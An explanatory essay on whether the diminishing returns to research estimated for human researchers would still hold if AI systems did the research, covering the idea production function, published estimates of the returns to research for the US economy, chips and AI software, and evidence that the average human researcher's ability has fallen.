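# Do diminishing returns to research change when AI does the research instead of humans?

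## What are diminishing returns to research, and why might AI change them?

Diminishing returns to research mean that extra research effort tends to yield less and less extra progress. Growth economists distinguish two causes. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and the remaining discoveries get harder as the easier ones are made. Economists model both causes with the idea production function, an equation that relates the speed of progress to the amount of research under way and the stock of past discoveries.

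The equation describes research done by people, but AI systems now do some research too. In August 2026 they completed 26 per cent of the AI company Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Forecasts of what happens as that share approaches 100 per cent usually keep the equation and the exponents that economists estimated from human research, and simply replace the human researchers with AI systems. Much of the disagreement about AI-driven growth is about whether those exponents still apply when AI does the research.

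### The idea production function

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how institutions should get ready for fast AI progress, use nearly the same form of the function. In the symbols of the latter:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the technology level, an index of what researchers have discovered so far. For a whole economy, economists usually measure it by total factor productivity, the output a country gets from each unit of its combined inputs. For AI, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use algorithmic efficiency, which rises as training a model to a given level of ability takes less computing power. They estimate that A, measured this way, rose 700-fold from 2019, when the language model GPT-2 was released, to 2026.

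The left-hand side of the equation is a growth rate, which measures percentage change. A rise from 100 to 110 therefore counts the same as a rise from 1,000 to 1,100, since both are 10%.

S is effective research effort, meaning the number of researchers working at a given moment, weighted by how good they are. The constant α covers everything else that affects research productivity, such as instruments, funding rules and laboratory practices. Doubling α doubles the speed of progress whatever the values of S and A. The two exponents represent the diminishing returns.

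λ, the parallelisation exponent, governs what happens when more researchers work at once. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists generally expect less than that, because of what they call "stepping on toes": two teams run the same experiment without knowing it, or five firms race for a patent that one of them would have won anyway. An exponent of this sort is an elasticity, meaning that 1 per cent more effort brings roughly λ per cent more speed.

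Suppose λ is 0.75, as in a worked example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. A hundred times as many researchers would then make progress 100^0.75, or about 32, times faster, so the average researcher would contribute about a third as much as before. Making progress ten times faster would require 21.5 times as many researchers.

The loss comes from doing the work at the same time, so a planner who can wait can avoid it by using fewer researchers for longer. Suppose one researcher working alone produces one unit of research a year, λ is 0.75, and ideas don't get harder to find, an assumption we make only for simplicity. A hundred researchers then produce 32 units in one year. Ten researchers produce 56 units in ten years, with the same hundred person-years of work, and one researcher produces 100 units in a hundred years.

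Patience does not change β, the difficulty exponent. Jones (2005), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares the problem to fishing in a pond that holds only 100 fish. Each catch makes the next one harder, and in research too the obvious ideas may go first, which is why the effect is called "fishing out". At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given research effort can deliver. At β = 2, each doubling cuts that rate to a quarter, and at β = 0 it leaves the rate unchanged.

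Many papers use another letter, φ, because they write the equation for the absolute amount of new technology per year instead of the percentage:

dA/dt = α × S^λ × A^φ

Dividing both sides by A turns this into the first equation, with β = 1 − φ. Past discoveries also help researchers, who use them as tools ("standing on shoulders"), and φ is the net effect of this help and of fishing out. If φ is 0.5, researchers who start from four times their predecessors' technology level add twice as much in absolute terms but achieve only half the percentage growth. Research can therefore become more productive in absolute terms while ideas get harder to find in the proportional sense that matters for growth rates.

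### From Romer to Jones

The economist Paul Romer's 1990 model has no diminishing returns of either sort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) places it at λ = 1 and β = 0, or φ = 1 in the other notation. In this model, a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever, and the growth rate rises if the number of researchers grows.

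That second implication did not fit the record. Research workforces in the industrialised countries had expanded greatly without growth speeding up to match. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, took this as evidence against the whole family of models and proposed a modified version of Romer's. The key change was to let φ fall below 1, which makes β positive. With a constant workforce, A then keeps rising, but its growth rate falls towards zero instead of staying constant.

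Steady growth in Jones's version requires a research effort that itself keeps growing. For the growth rate of A to hold still, S^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, which means that λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranged:

long-run growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. If r is 0.5 and research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 2 per cent. Equivalently, if research effort has been growing steadily, A doubles r times each time cumulative effort doubles. While researchers are human, the equation does not determine how fast S grows. Countries can raise the share of their people who do research, but in the long run population limits the number of researchers.

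### When better algorithms make more researchers

AI removes that separation. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI algorithms, and the stock of chips stays fixed. An algorithm that needs half the computation lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Effective research effort is then proportional to the technology level, S = c × A, where c stands for the chips. Putting this into the idea production function gives

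growth rate of A = α × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

Whether progress accelerates now depends on the exponent on A. If λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, each improvement lowers the growth rate, and if the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant. Since λ > β is equivalent to r > 1, progress accelerates exactly when returns to research exceed one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) contains this derivation for a fixed stock of computing power. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) derives the same comparison of λ with β for a whole economy, where machines replace researchers and the stock of machines grows with output.

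Suppose λ is still 0.75 and the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes AI researchers 12 months. If β is 0.5, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes about 16 per cent less time than the one before, so the first three take about 12, 10 and 8.5 months. Taken literally, the equation implies infinitely many doublings in a little over six years, so something outside it would have to slow progress before then. If β is 1, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes longer than the last, with the first three taking about 12, 14 and 17 months. The two cases look similar for the first year or two.

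Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration for progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. They distinguish it from full automation, which many writers have treated as enough to produce such acceleration. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. It might not under the equation above, because the gains could shrink with each generation. A first generation of AI researchers could double the performance of the next, which might then manage only a 1.5-fold gain. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also treats the outcome as depending on whether the feedback loop outweighs the loss of easy discoveries. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of one, from about a third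 for the US economy to between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI.

The threshold of one assumes that doubling A doubles the effective number of researchers. Better algorithms might also make each AI researcher more capable. A doubling of A could then be worth two doublings of S, and an r of just over one half would be enough. If a doubling of A were worth less than one doubling of S, the threshold would be above one. The derivation also assumes that researchers are the only input. Chan and colleagues list other limits on progress, including computing power for experiments, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take months.

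### Level shifts and exponent shifts

AI researchers would work around the clock, read faster than humans and not need years of training. Most advantages of this sort multiply research productivity once. This level shift changes α but leaves λ and β unchanged, so it does not weaken diminishing returns.

Jones gives the example of schooling. If 20 years of education doubles what a researcher can do, a workforce with that education is twice as productive as one without it, and stays twice as productive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the photocopier. The Xerox 914 of 1959 saved researchers trips to the library, presumably including researchers who were designing the next photocopier. This created a feedback loop, but it died out almost at once.

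The effect of changing an exponent, by contrast, depends on scale. The table compares the speed of progress, at a given technology level, after the number of researchers rises. The baseline is λ = 0.75. One alternative triples α, and the other raises λ to 1.

| Researchers, relative to the start | Speed at λ = 0.75 | Speed with α tripled | Speed at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.6 times | 17 times | 10 times |
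| 100 times | 32 times | 95 times | 100 times |
| 10,000 times | 1,000 times | 3,000 times | 10,000 times |

The level shift helps more when the expansion is modest. Beyond about 81 times the original workforce, the higher exponent helps more, and the gap keeps widening as the workforce grows. AI could take research effort well past that point, so a small error in λ matters more for AI than it did for human laboratories.

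A level shift also changes how fast the feedback loop runs, but whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on the exponents, because the condition r > 1 does not contain α. Tripling α in the accelerating example above would cut the first doubling from 12 months to 4 and shorten every later one in proportion. Tripling it in the fading example would shorten the doublings by the same factor, but progress would still slow down.

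Even so, a level shift can be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI matches experts at research for about what today's systems cost to run, one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. At λ = 0.75, a thousandfold increase in effort would initially make progress about 178 times faster if nothing else held it back. With r below one, this speedup would fade, but a great deal could happen first.

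Knowing r for human research isn't enough to predict r for AI research. Trammell and Korinek point out that the leading estimates recover only the ratio λ/β, so they don't show whether both exponents are high or both are low. Suppose two fields each have an r of one third, but λ is 0.3 and β is 0.9 in the first, while λ is 1 and β is 3 in the second. If AI researchers coordinated so well that they never duplicated each other's work, λ would be 1 in both fields. In the first field, r would rise to 1.1 and progress would accelerate. In the second, r would stay at one third because λ was already 1.

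AI's effect on the returns to research therefore depends on what determined the exponents λ and β for human research. Some possible causes lie in the subject matter and would also constrain AI. An experiment may have to wait for the result of another, and the easy discoveries in a field may already be gone. Other possible causes lie in the researchers. People duplicate work because they don't know what other laboratories are doing, expanding fields may recruit less able people, and people can consider only so many ideas at once when looking for new combinations. Economists estimated λ and β from data that reflect both kinds of cause, so the estimates don't show how much each contributed.

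## How large are the diminishing returns when humans do the research?

Published estimates of r, the returns to research, range from about 0.3 for the US economy to about 5 for the density of computer chips, with chess software at about 0.8. Economists know much less about the separate values of λ (crowding among researchers) and β (the growing difficulty of the work), because research effort and technology have mostly grown together.

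### Falling research productivity

Most later work starts from the measurements by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as a field's growth rate divided by its effective number of researchers, which is the number of highly educated workers that the field's research spending could hire at average earnings. Less able researchers tend to earn less, so they add less to this number, and the measure already makes some allowance for falling ability.

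The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by 35 per cent a year. The paper's 2017 working version uses the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers worldwide. Effective research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while chip density kept growing at roughly the same rate, so the industry needed 18 times as many researchers to achieve the same percentage growth. The increase ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold under other ways of dividing the spending of firms such as IBM and Samsung between chips and everything else.

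Across the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s while productivity growth slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell 41-fold. At that pace of decline, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

Bloom and colleagues estimate β from these trends by assuming that λ is 1 and dividing the annual fall in research productivity by the annual growth of A. The table gives the working paper's results, with r calculated as 1/β. The published paper has a slightly lower β for the US economy, 3.1, which makes r about 0.32.

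| Field | Period | Annual fall in research productivity | β if λ = 1 | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 4.4–7.3% | 3.8–6.3 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Sales of listed US firms | three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Chips have the lowest β in the table, but their research productivity fell faster than the economy's because chip density doubled more than 20 times over the period. With β at 0.2, each doubling raised the research effort needed to sustain a given growth rate by only about 15 per cent, but those increases compounded. US total factor productivity doubled fewer than two times after the 1930s, though with β at 3.1, each doubling means that almost nine times as many researchers are needed to sustain the same growth rate.

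The economy-wide figure may not apply to AI, because r varies between fields. An r of 0.3 is an average over activities as different as plant breeding and chip design, and the value for AI research could fall anywhere in the range across fields.

### Why steady growth reveals only the ratio

When growth is steady, λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A. We can therefore use data from a period of steady growth to estimate the ratio λ/β, but not λ or β separately.

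According to Erdil and colleagues, US total factor productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014, and research effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. Any λ fits those two averages if β is about 3.7 times as large. But different pairs of λ and β imply very different responses to a sudden increase in research effort, which AI might bring. The last two columns below show how much progress would initially speed up.

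| λ | β | Effort rises 10-fold | Effort rises 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.75 | 2.7 | 5.6 times | 178 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 times | 4 times |

A break in the trend would help to tell these cases apart. If research effort suddenly jumped, researchers could estimate λ from the immediate change in growth and β from how quickly the gain faded as A rose. US history contains few such breaks. Erdil and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.974 between the productivity and research series that Bloom and colleagues used. With a correlation that high, 67 annual observations provide about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones.

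Erdil and colleagues fitted both exponents anyway, using a version of the equation that includes random shocks. Their best estimates were 1.33 for λ and 5.4 for β, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5, and a ratio λ/β of about 0.25. They could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, has no effect on productivity growth. Hardly anyone believes that, but the estimate of r depends on the belief that research drives growth, which has to come from somewhere other than these two series.

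Bloom and colleagues say they chose λ = 1 as a benchmark. They argue that their spending measure already allows for differences in talent, and that a lower λ would shrink the fall in research productivity without reversing it. They also argue that crowding should matter less when research expands gradually than when it doubles in a year. They note that economists have not agreed on a value, and that λ could exceed one if researchers benefit from each other's presence. When they set λ to 0.75, US research productivity falls by 4.1 per cent a year instead of 5.3. Reducing the published β by the same proportion as this annual rate lowers it from 3.1 to about 2.4.

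### Direct estimates of λ

Some economists have tried to estimate λ directly, usually by comparing research spending or staff with patents. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects several of these studies. In 1988, Hall and co-authors studied US patents and estimated that the exponent on research inputs was between 0.16 and 0.34. Kortum estimated it at 0.12 to 0.3 in two studies in the early 1990s. Porter and Stern compared OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and got values from 0.2 to 0.85 depending on the specification.

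Erdil and colleagues also cite a 2020 meta-analysis of such estimates, which found an average exponent of only about 0.2, meaning strongly diminishing returns to adding research inputs. There were some signs of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher when economists measured research by labour and when they used instrumental variables, a technique that isolates changes in research effort with an outside cause.

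An exponent of 0.2 would mean severe crowding, since doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by only 15 per cent. But patent studies are a weak guide to the λ in the idea production function. Many relate a firm's patents to its own budget over a short period, when a sudden increase may go into higher salaries or projects that take years to pay off. Errors in the spending data also push the estimate towards zero. Other patents bias the estimate upwards, because an invention that a rival would have patented a month later counts as a full success, although society has gained almost nothing from the extra effort.

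Some patent studies also give estimates of β that differ from Bloom and colleagues'. In one set of Porter and Stern's estimates, the exponent on past discoveries, φ, is between 0.84 and 1.19, which puts β close to zero. However, Porter and Stern measure past discoveries by the stock of patents, and a country can accumulate patents much faster than it raises productivity.

Forecasters therefore tend to choose a λ and calculate β from it. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, takes an r of 1.25 for software from Erdil and colleagues because the ratio is what economists can estimate most reliably. It assumes a λ of 0.4 and divides that by r to get a β of 0.32. With a λ of 0.8, the same evidence would have given a β of 0.64.

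### Estimates for software and AI

Economy-wide figures may be a poor guide to AI research, so Erdil and colleagues also looked at software. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test each proposed change and record how much it improves its play. Erdil and colleagues converted those improvements into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain in strength, and used the result as A. They measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran.

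Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises this work, gives an r of 0.83 for Stockfish with a standard error of 0.15. The 95 per cent confidence interval would be roughly 0.5 to 1.1, which includes the threshold of one. The dataset is unusually good, but it has some oddities. Progress jumped in 2020, when developers added neural networks to the program, and the number of tests depends on computing time as well as on how many ideas people have.

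The other four fields were computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming and programs that solve logic puzzles known as SAT problems. The median estimate of r was above one in all four, but never by a statistically significant margin. For each field, Erdil and colleagues compared a single average growth rate for efficiency with growth in the number of people publishing on the subject, so they couldn't check whether the equation fits the field. Epoch AI therefore gives more weight to the chess result.

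Forethought applies similar reasoning to AI itself. Under steady growth, r equals the time research effort takes to double divided by the time efficiency takes to double. If efficiency doubles every 6 months and effort doubles every 12 months, r is 2.

Forethought's analysis draws on several measures of efficiency:

- The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months.
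- For language models, Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months.
- The cost of running a language model of given ability halved about every 3.6 months after November 2021, but cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for part of that.

Forethought estimates that language model efficiency doubles about every six months and concludes that it has probably grown faster than the number of researchers, which puts r above one. Cunningham and colleagues more recently estimated a 700-fold gain from 2019 to 2026, which implies a slower doubling time of about nine months.

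The result is sensitive to both parts of the ratio. If the number of researchers doubles every year, Epoch AI's range of 5 to 14 months for the doubling time of training efficiency gives an r between 2.4, well above the threshold, and about 0.9, just below it. The choice of which researchers to count can matter even more. If efficiency doubles every nine months, r is 1.3 for a leading laboratory that doubles its staff every year, but 4 for a worldwide field that takes three years to double. Neither count is obviously right, since laboratories use each other's published ideas but keep many of their own secret.

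Headcount has also become a poorer measure of effort, because AI systems do a growing share of the work. Counting only the people would understate how fast S is growing and so make r look too high. Attributing all the progress to researchers has the same effect, because research compute grew quickly over the same years.

Other errors make r look too low. Efficiency measures mostly track reductions in the computing power needed to do the same thing, and they can miss new abilities altogether. They also tend to leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting or giving a model access to tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single such technique often improved a model's performance on particular tasks as much as five times more training compute would.

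Estimates of r also suffer from selection bias, because economists can only make them where somebody has tracked progress, and people are more likely to track it in fields that are progressing. Researchers who studied algorithms of all kinds, including many unrelated to AI, found that nearly half of the families had hardly improved on large problems in decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year. Language models have been among the fast-improving families so far, but their record is short.

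*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the existing estimates rest on weak data and misspecified models, and that targeted experiments are the best way to improve them. A laboratory could address the identification problem directly by deliberately changing research effort while holding other inputs fixed, which would create the break in trend that the historical data lack.

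### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Some critics dispute the finding behind all of these estimates. One objection is to how Bloom and colleagues measure ideas. They count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, and a short comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions that benchmark. On an absolute measure, researchers in the chip industry became far more productive. A researcher in 2014 added more than 100,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as a researcher in 1971. Bloom and colleagues accept that their definition is a convention, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title.

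Across the US economy, ideas have become harder to find even when gains are measured in absolute instead of percentage terms, at least if λ is 1. US productivity roughly tripled while research productivity in percentage terms fell 41-fold, so the absolute gain per researcher still fell about 13-fold. But if λ is only 0.2, the 23-fold increase in research effort counts as less than a twofold increase, and nearly all of the 13-fold fall comes from crowding instead of harder ideas. The percentage measure is the relevant one for whether AI progress can sustain itself, because the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run grows in proportion to A.

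A second objection is that research still produces ideas as well as it ever did, and that the problem arises after the ideas are produced. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tested this with 45 years of data on patenting by all US firms. They found no general decline in the step from research to patents. Patents per unit of research input rose, and the percentage increase in patents from a given percentage increase in research stayed flat or rose. In the step from patents to growth, firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in labour productivity, and this relationship remained fairly steady. The part of firms' growth not explained by their patents declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* makes a related argument for a general audience, suggesting that ideas may have become harder to sell.

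Patent counts may be a poor measure of ideas. Changes in patent law can alter how many patents firms file, as Erdil and colleagues point out, and a modern patent might cover a smaller advance. An earlier version of the study by Fort and colleagues partly answers this objection, since it found little evidence of a long-run decline in high-quality patents. The steady link between patents and productivity is also evidence against patents having become less valuable.

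The case studies by Bloom and colleagues are harder to explain in terms of sales, because chip density and crop yields are physical measures that poor marketing or weak competition does not directly change. Keeping chip density growing at the same percentage rate took far more research, and research productivity also fell for corn, soybeans and wheat. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, similarly concludes from wider evidence that the required research effort has risen across a varied set of technologies. This could be consistent with firms patenting at a steady rate, since they may keep doing so by moving into new technologies as existing ones get harder to improve.

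If Fort and colleagues are right about the economy as a whole, a β of 3.1 overstates how quickly ideas get harder to find, because it also includes whatever else has slowed growth. AI researchers would then face milder diminishing returns than that figure implies, but their inventions would still be just as slow to raise output. The estimates for software avoid this problem because they measure technical efficiency directly, which does not depend on how well firms turn inventions into sales.

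## Does the average human researcher get worse as research expands?

The average human researcher probably gets worse as research expands, though the size of the fall is uncertain. Ekerdt and Wu (2026), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 52.6 per cent between 1960 and 2021, as research took in a growing share of the workforce. Economists who count researchers without adjusting for this fall will wrongly attribute the lost output to ideas getting harder to find or to crowding. Adding equally capable copies of an AI would not lower average ability in this way.

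The estimate covers only the effect of changes in who becomes a researcher. Ekerdt and Wu hold the distribution of ability in the population fixed, so they leave out better teaching or laboratory equipment that might have made everyone more productive. In effect, they compare the researchers of 2021 with the smaller, more selective group that would have done research if researchers' share of the workforce had stayed at its 1960 level. The study is forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, and its estimates have changed between drafts.

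### When expansion lowers average ability

Ekerdt and Wu build on the economist A. D. Roy's 1951 model, in which people choose occupations by comparative advantage. People become researchers if research pays them better than their other options, after allowing for how pleasant each job is. As research expands, it has to attract people with a smaller advantage in research over other work.

The people who join as research expands are not always worse researchers. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe could produce 10, 8 and 6 units of research a year, and each could earn the equivalent of 6 units elsewhere. Ana joins first because she gives up the least for each unit of research, and Chloe joins last, so average output falls from 10 to 9 to 8. Now suppose they could earn the equivalent of 16, 10 and 6 units elsewhere. Chloe then gives up the least for each unit, so she joins first and Ana joins last,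 and the average rises from 6 to 7 to 8.

Expansion therefore lowers average ability only if the people best suited to research relative to other work also tend to be the best researchers, which economists call positive selection. This does not hold in every growing sector. *Selection, Structural Transformation, and the Cost Disease of Services* (Shu) found that Americans who moved from manufacturing into professional services earned more than the people already working there, while those who moved into education, health and public services earned less.

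In Ekerdt and Wu's version of the model, people first decide whether to go to college, and graduates then choose between research and other graduate jobs. Everyone has a general ability that is useful in any graduate job, an ability specific to research, and an ability specific to other graduate work. Research can expand because more people go to college or because more graduates choose research, and these two changes can affect the average ability of researchers differently.

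### Where the extra researchers came from

The US National Survey of College Graduates asks people what they mainly do at work. Ekerdt and Wu count respondents as researchers if they work in science, engineering or a related occupation and their main activity is research or development. This is stricter than counting every scientist and engineer, many of whom do other work.

The usable surveys begin in 1993. Ekerdt and Wu extended the data back to 1960 by calculating the share of people in each occupation who do research and applying those shares to census records. They assume, for example, that the proportion of chemists doing research was about the same in 1960 as in recent surveys. The shares barely changed between 2003 and 2021, and two other ways of estimating the earlier numbers gave similar trends, but no survey shows what the shares were in the 1960s.

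The breakdown of the workforce by gender and race in the newest version implies the following totals.

| | 1960 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates as a share of the labour force | 9.7% | 38.9% |
| Researchers as a share of graduates | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Researchers as a share of the labour force | 0.8% | 2.2% |

Graduates became less likely to do research, but there were so many more of them that researchers' share of the workforce still nearly tripled. The effect on researchers' average ability therefore depends mostly on how the new graduates compared with the earlier ones.

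The pattern was similar in other rich countries. Across 18 OECD countries, researchers' share of the population doubled between 1980 and 2010, while their share of graduates fell by about a fifth. Ekerdt and Wu did not estimate the change in ability in these countries.

### Evidence from researchers' pay

One of the two ways Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings is by using the spread of pay. If colleges once admitted only people of high ability and later admitted people of lower ability too, graduates' abilities should have become more varied and their pay more unequal. In a draft covering 1960 to 2017, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) found that the variance of log earnings, a measure of percentage gaps in pay, roughly doubled among researchers, from about 0.20 to 0.42. It rose by a similar amount among other graduates. For a given expansion of college, the model estimates a larger gap in ability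 between existing and new graduates when the spread of pay increases more.

The spread of pay also helps separate the composition effect from crowding, which the parallelisation exponent λ represents. Crowding lowers what researchers produce but, in this model, doesn't widen the gaps between them. If a country's population doubles and the same share of people do research, average ability stays the same, but crowding increases because twice as many researchers can duplicate each other's work. Ekerdt and Wu call the composition effect transitional because it stops once researchers' share of the workforce stops rising.

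The other method compares people who leave research with those who stay. The graduate survey followed some respondents between 2010 and 2015, and about a fifth of the researchers among them moved to other work. The choice was probably close for people who switched, so their pay gives an idea of how able the last people to join research are. After adjusting for gender, race and Hispanic origin, Ekerdt and Wu found that leavers had earned 5.2 per cent less than researchers who stayed. Graduates who moved into research had earned 13.4 per cent more than those who stayed in other jobs. People near the boundary therefore seem less able than the typical researcher but more able than the typical graduate outside research. The Current Population Survey, a separate government survey, shows the same pattern for scientists and engineers as a whole.

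The comparison suggests that graduates who go into research are slightly more able, on average, than other graduates. Because a falling share of graduates went into research, this selection slightly raised researchers' average ability over the period. Almost all of the estimated overall fall in their average ability comes from the growth of college education.

That part of the result depends on Ekerdt and Wu's assumption that general ability is independent of the two specific abilities, which means that in their model college always attracts the people with the highest general ability first. The pay data determine only how strong this selection is. Much earlier research supports the assumption, and one outside estimate supports the estimated strength of the selection. Carneiro and Lee calculated in 2011 that the wage gap between graduates and other workers would have been about 30 per cent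 higher if the average ability of graduates had not fallen since 1960. Ekerdt and Wu's 2024 model gives 32 per cent.

### What falling ability does to φ and β

Ekerdt and Wu then recalculate φ, the exponent on past discoveries when progress is measured in absolute terms. With λ set to 1, steady growth implies

φ = 1 − (growth in number of researchers + growth in average ability) / growth of A

The 2024 drafts illustrate this with the number of researchers growing by 2.6 per cent a year and productivity by 1.5 per cent. If researchers' average ability is constant, φ is 1 − 2.6/1.5, or about −0.7. If it falls by 1.2 per cent a year, effective research effort grows by only 1.4 per cent a year, and φ rises to about 0.07. The difficulty exponent β, which is 1 − φ, then falls from about 1.7 to about 0.9.

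The table gives results from successive versions of Ekerdt and Wu's paper. The estimated fall in average researcher ability was largest in the May 2024 draft, at 60 per cent, and dropped to 48.9 per cent in the November draft. The last row applies the same illustrative growth rates to the newest estimate. Long-run growth is the rate the model predicts if population grows by 1 per cent a year.

| Version | Period | Fall in average ability | Fall per year | φ | Long-run growth |
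|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability held constant | 1960–2017 | none | none | −0.7 | 0.6% |
| May 2024 | 1960–2017 | 60% | 1.6% | 0.35 | 1.5% |
| November 2024 | 1960–2017 | 48.9% | 1.2% | 0.07 | 1.1% |
| July 2026 | 1960–2021 | 52.6% | 1.2% | 0.1 | 1.1% |

The annual rates in the table are compounded. The November draft also gives a rate of 0.86 per cent, but that is the total fall divided by 57 years. Using it would produce a φ of about −0.2 instead of 0.07.

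The growth rate for researchers is a bigger problem. The same draft reports that their number grew sixfold between 1960 and 2017, which is 3.1 per cent a year. Growth of 2.6 per cent a year would have produced only a 4.4-fold increase. The draft also reports that researchers' share of the workforce tripled, but the shares used in its estimation rise only 2.3-fold, from about 0.6 to 1.4 per cent.

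The newest data largely confirm the faster growth rate. Researchers' share of the workforce nearly tripled between 1960 and 2021, and the workforce more than doubled, so the number of researchers rose between six- and sevenfold, which is again about 3.1 per cent a year. The choice of growth rate affects r, the returns to research. The next table shows how, with productivity growth held at 1.5 per cent a year and the fall in ability at 1.2 per cent a year.

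| Growth in researchers | φ, constant ability | φ, falling ability | r, constant ability | r, falling ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | −0.7 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 1.07 |
| 3.1% a year | −1.1 | −0.3 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Allowing for researchers' ability lifts r, the US economy's returns to research, to just above one if we assume the slower growth rate. With the faster rate, which fits the newest data better, r rises by about two-thirds but stays below one. The correction is substantial in both cases, but we can't conclude from these figures that r exceeds one.

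The faster rate also helps interpret the newest abstract of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, in which Ekerdt and Wu describe the ability-adjusted decline in research productivity as half that in earlier work. If growth is steady while the number of researchers rises more than sixfold, output per researcher falls more than sixfold. Halving average ability accounts for a factor of two, leaving a fall of just over threefold. But β depends on annual rates of change, and the annual decline shrinks by only about two-fifths, from 3.1 to 1.9 per cent.

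### Why the spending measure misses most of the fall

Bloom and colleagues measure research input by dividing research spending by graduates' average earnings. This partly adjusts for researchers' ability, but Ekerdt and Wu point out that it corrects too little when graduates in general become less able.

Dividing research spending by the average graduate's earnings corrects for researchers becoming less able relative to other graduates, but not for a fall in ability that affects both groups. Suppose 100 researchers each earn $100,000, the same as the average graduate. Spending is $10 million, which gives 100 effective researchers. If ability and pay then halve among all graduates, including researchers, spending falls to $5 million and average earnings to $50,000. The calculation still gives 100 effective researchers, although the true figure is 50. Ekerdt and Wu attribute nearly all of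 the fall in researchers' average ability to the growth in college attendance, so the spending series does not correct for most of it.

The correction matters less when measured effort grows faster, as it did in Erdil and colleagues' US data. If average ability fell by 1.2 per cent a year, their r would rise only from 0.27 to 0.36.

### Is pay a good measure of ability?

The most serious weakness is that Ekerdt and Wu attribute all of the growth in pay inequality among graduates to selection. Pay gaps could have widened for other reasons, such as firms competing harder for a few stars or new technology raising the value of particular skills. Pay also became more unequal among workers without degrees, though by less. Ekerdt and Wu considered subtracting that increase but didn't, because pay among those workers seems to reflect conditions specific to their jobs. They also note that the bias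 could go the other way if other influences narrowed pay gaps among graduates.

With the log-normal distribution of ability that Ekerdt and Wu assume, attributing only half of the extra inequality to selection would shrink the estimated fall in ability by less than half, to roughly 40 per cent. Under that distribution, colleges take in much less able people as the college-educated share of the workforce grows from a tenth to well over a third, even when differences in ability are moderate.

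The distribution itself is harder to check. The comparison of leavers and stayers covers only 2010 to 2015, and the model extrapolates from those years back to 1960. The 2024 model also matches the growth in pay inequality better than its starting level. In the model, the variance of researchers' log earnings in 1960 is 0.35, compared with about 0.20 in the data. Ekerdt and Wu suggest that the data understate inequality because surveys cap the highest reported earnings and miss some top earners.

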